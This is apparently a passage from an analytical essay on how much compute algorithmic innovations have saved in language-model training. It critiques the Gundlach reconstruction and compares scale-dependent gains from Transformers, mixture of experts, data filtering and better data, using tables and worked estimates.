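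The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data is better supported than the size of the gain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-tested the method under various perturbations and confirmed the original guidance. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that choices in training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions. The two findings can be reconciled because the loss changes little near the best division. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer can therefore get the ratio somewhat wrong without wasting much compute. This matters because the refitted formula is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

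### What developers did

The gain function measures the saving for a developer who followed the Kaplan allocation exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models it is unclear which rule, if any, the developers used. GPT-3 did not follow the Kaplan allocation, which for its budget of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens with the factor of two. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

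Gopher also trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest model of the group, on 270 billion. Developers seem to have settled on a fixed amount of text and used additional compute to train larger models. Their models were undertrained, but less so than they would have been under the Kaplan allocation.

The last two columns use the formula to show how many times more compute each model used than a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data would have needed for the same loss.

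| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Excess, published constants | Excess, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280B | 300B | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530B | 270B | 6.3× | 3.0× |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 1.2× | 1.0× |

For GPT-3's budget, the published gain function gives 11×, nearly four times the historical saving even if the function's constants are right. With the refitted constants, training the largest models of 2020 to 2022 wasted between a third and two thirds of their compute. This waste cost a lot of money, but avoiding it would account for only a small part of a 22,000-fold gain. The excess compute rises with budget across these three models, as expected if developers kept the amount of training text fixed while their budgets grew.

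### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla allocation minimises training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, which was a sensible target when training used most of the compute. Running a model also takes about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that smaller models reduce the compute needed to run them.

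The refitted formula implies that a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, needs about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, or around 100 per parameter. That takes 1.3 times Chinchilla's training compute, or about 1.8 × 10^23 extra FLOP. In use, the smaller model needs 7 × 10^10 fewer operations per token, so it makes up for the extra training compute after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens, less than twice the number Chinchilla trained on. A model of 17.5 billion parameters would need about 29 trillion training tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute, because at that size the penalty for having too few parameters accounts for most of the permitted loss. These figures are rough because they extrapolate to ratios far from 20 tokens per parameter.

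Developers now do this on purpose. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls the approach "inference-optimal" training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained so that they are cheap to run. In a comparison based on training compute alone, the 35-billion-parameter model would count as 1.3 times less efficient than Chinchilla, although its developer may use far less compute on it overall. Estimates of algorithmic progress that compare released models by training compute will therefore understate recent gains to the extent that developers have used more training compute to make models cheaper to run.

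## Reconstructing the historical gain from its parts

The Transformer and the Chinchilla allocation both save more compute in larger runs, so the ablations on tiny models understated their effect. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimated both gains at the scale of a 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and multiplied them by the gain from smaller refinements. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, compared with only about 16-fold for the same innovations in the smallest runs. It is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

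### The three factors

| Step | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with the Kaplan allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan allocation to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| All three | about 3,360× | 100% |

The team never trained a Transformer with the Kaplan allocation. They extended the fitted lines for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer to 2023 compute, which gives a gain of about 1,300-fold for a Transformer with well-allocated compute. To represent a developer who followed the Kaplan rule, they used the rebalancing formula to divide that gain by 3.7, which gives about 352. The second row restores the factor of 3.7.

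The rebalancing factor therefore cancels out of the total. Replacing 3.7 with 2.3, the value from the refitted Chinchilla constants, raises the first factor to about 570 and leaves the product at 3,360. Doubts about the rebalancing formula affect how the gain is divided between the first two steps, but not the shortfall from 22,000. Ho and colleagues separately estimated the rebalancing gain at 2× to 4× for the largest models of the time, which fits either value.

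The third factor combines the 1.33× measured for the four components that the Retro Transformer reverts and a flat 2× for mixture of experts. The 2× comes from published comparisons, which mostly found 2× or a little less. The total leaves out better data and tokenizers. It also leaves out the switch from SGD to AdamW, because the LSTM and both Transformers in the scaling runs used Adam or AdamW.

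The log share in the last column divides credit among factors that multiply, by taking each factor's logarithm as a share of the total's logarithm. The natural logarithms of 352, 3.7 and 2.6 are 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96, which add up to 8.13, the logarithm of the total. The two scale-dependent steps contribute 7.17 of that, or 88%. The four post-2017 components account for only about 3%.

The reconstruction also looks more complete on a logarithmic scale, where 3,360 is 81% of the way to 22,000, than as an ordinary fraction, which is 15%. Gundlach and colleagues write that they can account for the majority of the gains, but this is true only on the logarithmic scale.

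### Whose compute is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP comes from a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models, whose training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. It is well below the compute of the largest models of 2023, since GPT-3 had already used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, some 23 times more. Extending the same fits to GPT-3's compute would raise the total from 3,360 to roughly 9,000, so the choice of trend line affects the result about as much as any single innovation apart from the Transformer.

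Because the slopes differ, it also matters which of the two methods gets the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The numbers below are calculated from the rounded fits that Gundlach and colleagues published, so they are approximate.

Suppose the LSTM is trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Its fitted excess loss is 39.7 · C^(−0.067), or about 1.31, for a total loss of about 3.2. The Retro Transformer's fit, 74.9 · C^(−0.089), reaches the same loss at about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/230 of the LSTM's compute.

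With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Retro Transformer would reach an excess loss of about 0.81, or a loss of about 2.7. The LSTM's line doesn't reach that loss until about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1,400 times as much compute.

| Who gets 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^19 | about 230× |
| Transformer | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^22 | about 1,400× |

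The published factors, 352 and 3.7, multiply to about 1,300, so the paper's figure corresponds to the second row. Using the first row would reduce the total from 3,360 to about 600, which is nearly 40 times smaller than 22,000.

The first row shows how much compute a Transformer would need to match an LSTM trained with 2023 levels of compute. The second shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 Transformer. The second is the better comparison with the 22,000-fold estimate, since effective compute is measured the same way. But it requires extrapolating further from the data, to a far larger LSTM.

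Multiplying the factors is an approximation, because it treats each gain as a fixed number when some gains grow with scale. A modern Transformer with mixture of experts and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP performs as well as a Retro Transformer with 2.6 times as much compute. At that larger budget, the Retro Transformer's own lead over the LSTM is about 1,900-fold instead of 1,400-fold. Accounting for this would raise the total by a little over a third, to about 4,600, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

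### How far the lines extend beyond the data

The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends the Transformer line by nearly five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating". It adds that scale-dependence might itself depend on scale, so a difference in slope measured between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP may not persist at 10^22.

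The LSTM's line has to be extrapolated further, from the roughly 10^17 FLOP used to train the largest LSTM to 1.8 × 10^25, about eight orders of magnitude. At the experiments' ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train an LSTM with about 270 billion parameters. The LSTMs in the fit have a single layer, so this one would have a single layer about 180,000 units wide, compared with 384 in the largest one the team trained. A deeper LSTM with as many parameters might do considerably better, in which case the real gain is smaller.

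Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the two exponents, which is 0.093 − 0.067 = 0.026. They made the gap 25% smaller or larger and recalculated in two ways:

| Method | Gap 25% smaller | As fitted | Gap 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored at 10^16 FLOP | 485× | 3,360× | 35,860× |
| Not anchored | 17× | 3,360× | 2.16 million× |

Anchoring makes the lines pivot at 10^16 FLOP, where the team has data, so the gain they measured there stays the same and only the extrapolated part changes. Without an anchor, changing the slope also shifts the lines at 10^16 FLOP. The rounded fits give nearly the same unanchored figures if the LSTM's exponent changes while its constant stays at 39.7. That constant is the line's height at 1 FLOP, so the line pivots 16 orders of magnitude below the first data point.

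The unanchored range is too wide to take as a real margin of error, because both of its LSTM lines contradict the experiments. At 10^16 FLOP, the flatter line predicts a loss of about 6.2 and the steeper one about 4.5, while the fit to the actual runs gives about 5.3. The anchored range is the relevant one, and it still spans a factor of 74.

The LSTM's tuning could plausibly cause a 25% error in the gap, which corresponds to an LSTM exponent of 0.0605 or 0.0735 instead of 0.067. Lowering the exponent by only 0.001, which is within the statistical margin of the fit, raises the total by about 40%. An exponent of 0.062 would close the entire 6.5-fold shortfall.

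### Two versions of the total

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 for 2012 to 2023. It used the same factors of 3.7 and 2.6 as the current version, from November 2026, but its factor for the move from the LSTM to the Transformer was 725 instead of 352. The scale-dependent share was 89%, and the total fell short of 22,000 by a factor of only 3.2.

The revision halved the total even though the measured gain at small scale rose from 6.3× to 7.9× at a loss of 5.3. The largest LSTMs in the earlier experiments had 11.2 million parameters, and the largest in the current ones have 20.5 million. A modest amount of extra work on small models therefore changed the estimate for large ones by a factor of two, and the next revision could easily change it by as much again.

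The older figures are still common. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues in the ICML 2026 listing, for a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930. In August 2026, Forethought used the first version's numbers, including a 21,400-fold gain by 2025 and a 91-fold gain for the Transformer in 2017. The current version puts the Transformer's gain at about 77-fold. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the team's own lab, attributes 91% of the gain to the two scale-dependent steps, but this is the older share at 2025 compute, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

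The 21,400 figure is the most likely to mislead, because its closeness to 22,000 is a coincidence. It is the gain over an LSTM at 2025 compute, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues ends in 2023. Epoch AI also discusses a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP from the first version, but that version's figure for the matching period was 6,930.

### What fills the shortfall

In their first version, Gundlach and colleagues suggested that the rest of the gain could come from better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations they hadn't counted. Their rough figures of 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers would together reduce the current shortfall from 6.5-fold to about 1.4-fold. The comparison with the nanoGPT speedrun suggests that uncounted innovations could add another 2.4×. The product of all three is 11.5, nearly twice what is needed. Since each figure is uncertain and they probably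 overlap, one could easily choose a combination that gives exactly 22,000, so such a match would be weak evidence that these factors explain the gain.

The LSTM in the experiments is also better than the LSTMs developers had in 2012. The team trained it with AdamW, a cosine learning-rate schedule and GPT-2's tokenizer, on far more varied text than most developers used then. Developers of early Transformers also wasted compute in ways that the reconstruction ignores. Gundlach notes that GPT-2's developers probably passed over the same text about ten times, and says that older models may have been trained much less efficiently than the Kaplan rule implies. The reconstruction compares only well-run training, so it leaves out the benefit of dropping these practices, which an estimate from published models would include.

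The 22,000-fold gain also covers a different period, the nine years from 2014, whereas the reconstruction covers the eleven years from 2012. If compute requirements had halved every eight months for all eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, or 28 times the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed gain averages about 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.8× a year that an eight-month halving time implies.

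### Whether the match is confirmation

The reconstruction comes within a factor of 6.5 of an independent estimate, but this agreement is weak support for both, mainly because the estimate is so uncertain. The interval that Ho and colleagues give extends down to a 28-fold gain, and their Megatron-LM comparison implies a gain of about 600. The anchored range of 485 to 35,860 includes both 600 and 22,000, so we can't use the reconstruction to determine which is closer to the truth.

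Selection bias also makes the target less certain, and correcting for it could make the reconstruction too high instead of too low. Whitfill suggests that the bias inflated the yearly rate by a factor of nine. Correcting the rate by that factor would reduce the 22,000-fold total to about threefold, and the reconstruction would be about a thousand times too high. Even a twofold error in the rate, the size that Whitfill's simulation produced, would reduce the total to about 150-fold and make the reconstruction more than 20 times too high. If the ninefold error applied to the total instead of the rate, the true total would be about 2,400-fold and the reconstruction would be only slightly too high.

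The threefold total is probably too low, since the published translation results alone suggest a larger gain for the Transformer. But these cases show that the size and even the direction of the mismatch depend on a correction that nobody has determined precisely.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gains depend on scale, the regression behind the 22,000-fold estimate has the wrong form, and there is little reason to use its total as the target for the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Most models in the regression used less compute than that. At 10^20 FLOP, near the middle of the dataset on a logarithmic scale, the same parts would give a gain of only about 700-fold.

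Anson Ho takes a similar view in the review for Epoch AI, saying there seems to be no clean way to compare the two kinds of number directly. He gives the paper considerable weight as a plausible explanation of why measured progress has been several-fold a year, but doesn't think it settles the question.

A better test would start from the models in the original dataset. Researchers could use the fitted LSTM and Transformer curves to predict each model's loss from its date, size and amount of training text, then fit the original formula to those predicted losses. If this fit gave a halving time of about eight months, scale-dependent savings would explain the original estimate, including why a formula with no scale-dependence produced it. A very different halving time would mean that something else, such as better data, caused much of the measured progress.

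The reconstruction does support the more limited conclusion that a few innovations can produce a gain in the hundreds or thousands if their advantage grows with compute. Even the low end of the anchored range is about 30 times larger than the gain from the same innovations in small runs.

### Progress relative to what

The 3,360-fold gain is relative to an LSTM. When gains depend on scale, choosing another reference algorithm changes both the total gain and the rate of progress.

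Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of models. Each year, a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with the same methods but more compute, in line with the historical trend. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2×, a growth rate of 0%.

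The rounded fits show where the 63% comes from. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.1, so the trend of 4.2-fold more compute a year raises the gain by about 60% a year. All of that growth comes from using more compute with an unchanged method.

Using a Transformer that follows the Kaplan allocation as the reference gives a third result. By the published rebalancing formula, the gain relative to it grows by about 30% a year between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and about 60% a year between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

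| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth in the gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM | about 63% |
| Transformer with the Kaplan allocation | about 30% to 60%, rising with compute |
| Dense modern Transformer | 0% |

The paper concludes that even if the gain over LSTMs were certain to keep growing by 63% a year, this would be no reason to expect any improvement over today's models. That is a stronger claim than the usual warning that past progress may not continue. The most recent good method is a more useful reference than the LSTM for forecasting what new methods will add. Comparing with the LSTM helps estimate how much worse off developers would be today if nobody had invented the Transformer.

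The 0% also depends on mixture of experts reducing compute by a constant factor of two. If its advantage over a dense Transformer grows with compute, the same series of models would show progress even against the dense reference, again without any new invention.

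## Innovations whose gains grow, stay constant or disappear

The reconstruction uses a constant 2× saving for mixture of experts, but researchers who measured the saving at several scales found that it grows with scale. Researchers have tested few other methods this way. The gains from some of them stay constant, while the gains from others shrink or reverse.

### Mixture of experts

In a dense Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many networks of the same size or smaller, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more operations per token.

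Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models to see how the saving changes with scale. Their mixture-of-experts models used 1/64 of the expert parameters for any one token. The team also split each expert into G smaller ones and had the router pick G times as many, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but lets the router match experts to tokens more precisely. Their fitted formulas are

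Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

Mixture of experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

where N counts all parameters, active or not. They conclude that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that the saving passes 40× above 10^25 FLOP.

The published constants, combined with the losses the team lists for its recommended models, imply a flatter curve, with savings of about 16× at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, 19× at 2 × 10^20 and 28× at 5 × 10^25. Rounding in the exponents could explain the difference from 40×. The upper end is a long extrapolation, because the largest model activated about 86 million parameters per token and so no run can have used much more than 7 × 10^19 FLOP. The irreducible loss of 0.47 is also far below the 1.7 to 2.0 that other groups estimate for web text.

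Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found a smaller saving that grows faster. They trained over 300 models at the company Ant Group, and first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and division between model size and text for each compute budget. With experts of the best size, their fitted law comes to roughly

f(C) = (A + 0.016)^(1.03 − 0.076 · log10 C)

where A is the share of experts active for each token. If A is 3.1%, the gain is about 4.5× at 10^20 FLOP, 7× at 10^22 and 11× at 10^24. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 1.26. The experiments behind the law covered budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

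They then tested the prediction of 7× by training two large models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

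This supports a large gain, but 7× may be a little high. The dense model trained on 164 tokens per parameter, well above the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a larger dense model trained on fewer tokens would have reached the same loss with about two-thirds of the compute, which would cut the gain to about 5×. The mixture-of-experts model may have been just as far from its own best balance of parameters and tokens, and correcting for that would raise the gain again.

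### Why the estimates disagree

Forethought compares the two results, 20× at 10^20 FLOP and 7× at 10^22 FLOP. They differ more at the same compute, since Tian and colleagues' law gives only 4.5× at 10^20 FLOP.

Tian and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference. The other team kept a smaller share of its experts active, defined expert size differently, and used the same training settings in every experiment. The first two explain little of it, since putting the other team's active share and expert size into Tian and colleagues' law raises the gain at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.5× to about 5.5×.

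The training settings are therefore the most likely cause of the difference between the estimates. Tian and colleagues found that, at large compute, mixture-of-experts models do best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, so using the same settings for both could easily favour one of them. Nobody has rerun the 2024 experiments with separate tuning, but the lower estimate seems better supported because it comes from a study that tuned both kinds of model and then checked the law on a much larger pair.

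Smaller experts don't explain the gap between 2× and 20× either, because Krajewski and colleagues' constants imply that full-size experts would already save about 11× at 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Using 7× instead of 2× in the reconstruction would raise its total from 3,360 to about 12,000, within a factor of two of 22,000. But this would be historically inaccurate, because fine-grained experts became common in research only in 2024 and the estimate ends in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may be scale-dependent and leave them out for this reason.

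The growth matters more for their example of a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year, where they found no progress relative to a dense Transformer. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the gain grows by about 15% a year under Tian and colleagues' law, and by about 9% a year if the gain doubles from 20× to 40× between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP.

Clark and colleagues (2022) found the opposite: the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrank with size until dense models overtook them. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so their larger models were increasingly undertrained. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both attribute the result to this undertraining, since mixture-of-experts models need more training text to do well. In Tian and colleagues' large pair of models, the dense model learned faster early on, and the mixture-of-experts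 model caught up later.

The explanation is plausible, but Krajewski and colleagues' formula doesn't reproduce the reversal. At 130 billion tokens, its penalty for limited text is 0.72 for mixture of experts and 1.04 for dense models, so the dense models would never overtake the mixture-of-experts models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2026, examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in the loss formula rather than the exponents. The gain would stay roughly constant under those conditions.

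### Multi-query attention and the compute-dependent label

Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text but hardly changes the compute needed to train it. A Transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. When it generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token in every head to avoid recomputing them. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so this storage shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads.

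Noam Shazeer introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it on small translation models. Models using it scored 28.5 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 28.4 with ordinary attention, and a training step took about the same time. Generating each token took 3.8 microseconds instead of 46. Josephson says the benefit wasn't obvious at first because memory didn't limit small models. The benefit became important as models grew, and developers adopted the method in large ones such as PaLM and Falcon.

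Sanderson and colleagues put multi-query attention in their compute-dependent group for this reason, along with the Transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts. They put layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the compute-independent group. But they define the groups by the gain in training compute, and they estimate that gain at about 1× for multi-query attention, whose growing benefit is in memory and generation speed. FlashAttention also saves time rather than operations, yet it is in the compute-independent group.

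Their experiments don't separate the groups well. Between the 50-million- and 110-million-parameter models, the measured gain of multi-query attention rose from 0.67 to 0.93, and that of sparse attention from 0.52 to 0.96. The gains of layer normalization and rotary encoding, which should have stayed the same, fell by about 23% and 28%. The gains of all the methods were closer to 1 in the larger model, which could have a common cause, such as stopping every run after 50,000 steps.

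The results for sparse attention also seem to contain an error. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps (3.418 against 3.542), so its gain should be at least 1, but Sanderson and colleagues report 0.96. Layer normalization got a gain of 1.42 despite ending at a higher loss than sparse attention, 3.498. If the losses are right, sparse attention already helped at 110 million parameters, which would fit their classification better than the published gain does.

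The saving from sparse attention depends more directly on the length of the text than on compute. In a text of n tokens, full attention compares about n² pairs, while one sparse version compares about n√n. This reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about √n, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens and 1,000 for a million. A large model trained on short passages would therefore benefit less than a small one trained on very long passages.

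The team also suggests that compute-dependent methods all change attention, but warns that this pattern may be spurious. Mixture of experts doesn't fit it, because, as the paper notes, that method usually replaces the feed-forward layers. The team never trained a mixture-of-experts model, and Josephson acknowledges that they sorted the methods using the literature and these experiments, not tests at many scales. The label is a reasonable guess for each method but a weak basis for predicting how a new one will scale.

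### Data filtering

Most developers filter web text before training, removing pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that filtering helps small training runs but hurts large enough ones.

The researchers didn't have the resources to train on all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it. The loosest kept 50% of the sample. RefinedWeb, a widely used set of cleaning rules, kept 13%. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, also removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of increasing size for increasing numbers of steps, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

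At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With 15 million parameters, a model trained on it seemed unlikely to catch up with models trained on four of the five filtered datasets, even after 100 billion tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered sample overtook every filter if training lasted long enough, and did so earlier in larger models. The best loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. This result is stronger than it might look because the tests, which included educational web pages and clean synthetic text, probably favoured filtering.

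There seem to be two reasons for this. The filtered text runs out, and the model learns less and less from it when it is repeated hundreds of times. Large models can also learn from text that confuses small ones. For example, web pages with their words in random order still show which words occur together. Adding such pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but most of the mixtures improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training.

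Compared with training on unfiltered text, filtering gives a gain that starts above 1 and falls below 1 as compute grows. Once training on the filtered text can no longer reach as low a loss as training on the full sample, no amount of compute makes up the difference.

The reversal would occur far beyond the scale of current training runs. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, using only the RefinedWeb filter. They extrapolated that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens might become better than training on its filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. Forethought puts current training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 times less. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the archive, enough for a run of roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter without repeating any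 data. Stricter filters leave less data, and DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens would be enough for only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Filtering still helps when text is plentiful. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models of several sizes did better on eight common tasks when trained on 172 billion tokens selected from three web datasets than when trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. This is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' result because the 172 billion tokens were chosen from a much larger supply.

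### Attention Latent Feedback

Some methods seem to give the same gain at every scale. The optimizers SGD and AdamW gave nearly parallel lines in the LSTM experiments, and so did the Retro and modern Transformers. A recent example is Attention Latent Feedback, an architecture change that Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) published in November.

When a model generates text, it finishes all its layers for one token before it starts the next. In ordinary attention, each layer uses only its own results for earlier tokens. With Attention Latent Feedback, each layer can also use the deeper layers' results for the token just before. This adds only about 1% more operations during generation. Training takes more additional compute, because the model normally processes all the tokens at once and the deeper results aren't available yet. The model therefore processes the text twice during the last quarter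 of training, which raises total training compute by a factor of 1.253.

They tested it on three mixture-of-experts models:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Loss without | Loss with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 48 billion | 2.0577 | 2.0333 | 0.024 |
| 2.6 billion | 81 billion | 1.9400 | 1.9170 | 0.023 |
| 4.0 billion | 128 billion | 1.8456 | 1.8238 | 0.022 |

At the smallest size, the ordinary model needed 1.38 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss. Dividing by the extra training compute gives a net saving of 1.10×. Xiong and colleagues say this saving roughly disappears if the developer can also enlarge the ordinary model.

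The table supports this at all three sizes. Judging by how fast the ordinary model's loss falls from row to row, the reductions are equivalent to using about 1.23×, 1.24× and 1.25× as much compute, almost exactly what the second pass requires. The 1.38× figure is higher because these models had already trained on 791 tokens per active parameter, and training a model of fixed size on even more text is an inefficient way to lower its loss.

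The range of compute is only about sevenfold, but that is enough to rule out rapid growth in the gain. If the gain grew as fast as the one Tian and colleagues found for mixture of experts, it would be about 1.5× at the largest size. The method could still help a developer who wants a better model that is no more expensive to run.

### Rankings that change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs at up to five sizes. Every model trained for the same number of steps on web text, so the ratio of two models' operations per step equals the ratio of their training compute. The gains below come from interpolating between the losses of the plain Transformers.

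| Size | Switch Transformer | Gated Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.0× | – |
| Small | 1.6× | 1.2× | 0.8× | 0.4× |
| Base | 1.8× | 1.4× | 0.9× | 0.2× |
| Large | 1.9× | 1.3× | 0.6× | 0.1× |
| XL | 0.7× | 1.0× | 0.7× | – |

The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model that uses one expert per token. Its gain grew over four sizes and then collapsed at the fifth. Tay and colleagues warn against trusting the fifth result because they scaled the largest Switch model badly. The other four results are consistent with later evidence that the gain grows, and with the 2× figure that Gundlach and colleagues used.

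The gated Transformer uses a feed-forward design similar to SwiGLU, and its gain was fairly steady until the largest size. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search over designs, had a slightly lower loss than the plain Transformer at the smallest size but used 8% more compute. It fell behind at every larger size. The Performer approximates attention so that its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, and it did worse as it got larger.

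Loss isn't always a good guide to usefulness. At the smallest size, a model built on lightweight convolutions reached nearly the same loss as the plain Transformer, 2.50 against 2.47. But after both models were trained further on a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 51 and the Transformer scored 69.

Small tests can undervalue a method whose overhead takes up a larger share of a small model's compute. In Krajewski and colleagues' analysis, the compute used for routing grows in proportion to the model's width and the number of experts, while the compute for the rest of each layer grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore halves routing's compute relative to the rest of the layer. In a model 256 units wide, splitting experts 64 ways made the results worse. By their formulas, the best split is eight-way at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and 64-way at 6 × 10^24, so a researcher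 who tested only small models would reject the setting that suits large ones. But Tian and colleagues found that the best expert size stayed about the same at every budget they tested, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Small tests can also make a method look better than it is, because the method may fix a problem that larger models don't have. Filtering helps when a model is too small to make use of poor text, or when a run needs only a fraction of the available text. A large enough run can use poor text and needs all the text available. To detect this, Mohri and colleagues had to shrink the supply of text along with the model. If they had trained small models on the full archive, the text would never have run out and filtering would have looked better at every size.

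## Better data against better model recipes, 2019 to 2025

Most of the experiments so far, other than those on filtering, changed the model and kept the training text fixed, so they can't show how much compute better text has saved compared with better models. Patel and Han (2026) varied both in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They estimate that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

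### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model with a newer optimizer, positional encoding, normalization, activation function and initialization. The datasets start with OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which was built by using a trained classifier to pick out useful text from scrapes of the whole internet.

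The pair then trained the recipes on the datasets in different combinations, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. That is about 50 times the compute Gundlach and colleagues used for their largest Transformer, and about one ten-millionth of the compute used for a current frontier run.

Losses on different training sets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han compared scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Test scores are noisier than loss, and converting them into compute amplifies the noise. If a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 5 points, an error of one point would change the estimated compute gain by a factor of about 1.6. Patel and Han trained with multiple random seeds to reduce this noise.

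Extra seeds don't help if a recipe's settings suit one model size better than another. Developers designed most of these recipes for models with billions of parameters, and a learning rate that works well at that size may work poorly at 290 million. Tuning matters more for the recipe estimate than for the data estimate, because a badly tuned recipe does badly on every dataset.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
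|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Product of the two | about 44× | about 1.9× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The recipe figure is close to estimates from other methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply about 1.3× a year for 2019 to 2023, and Byrnes estimated roughly 30% a year for refinements since 2018. The nanoGPT speedrun, which also holds the data fixed, gives a higher rate, 1.6× a year. Over six years that would be about 17×, more than Patel and Han's gain from data, though part of the speedrun's gain comes from tricks that suit only that benchmark.

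### Why the two gains don't multiply to 44

Patel and Han also fitted a simple additive model to the test scores:

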